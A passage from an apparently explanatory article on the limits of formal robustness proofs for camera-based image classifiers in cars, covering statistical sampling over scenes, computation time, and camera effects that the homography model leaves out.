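Each proof also covers only one picture, and a car will meet scenes that nobody has checked. Random sampling partly addresses this. If proofs succeed for 3,000 independently sampled scenes, then with 95% confidence fewer than one scene in a thousand contains a position in the range that changes the label. This is a much stronger result than a low flip rate over a few tested positions. But at the speed Durand and colleagues achieved on CIFAR-10, 3,000 proofs for one kind of movement would take a laptop about 66 days, and a single failure would weaken the conclusion.

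The most serious gap for real cameras is that the formula used to predict the picture, a homography, leaves out motion blur, automatic exposure, sensor noise and the distortion from row-by-row recording. The phone never moved in the water-bottle flip described earlier, so a proof about movement alone could not have ruled it out.

Engineers can measure how much this matters by photographing, for example, a road sign from several measured positions within the range and comparing each photograph with the verifier's limits for every pixel. If any pixel falls outside its limits, the proof does not apply to that photograph, and engineers must widen the limits before relying on the proof.
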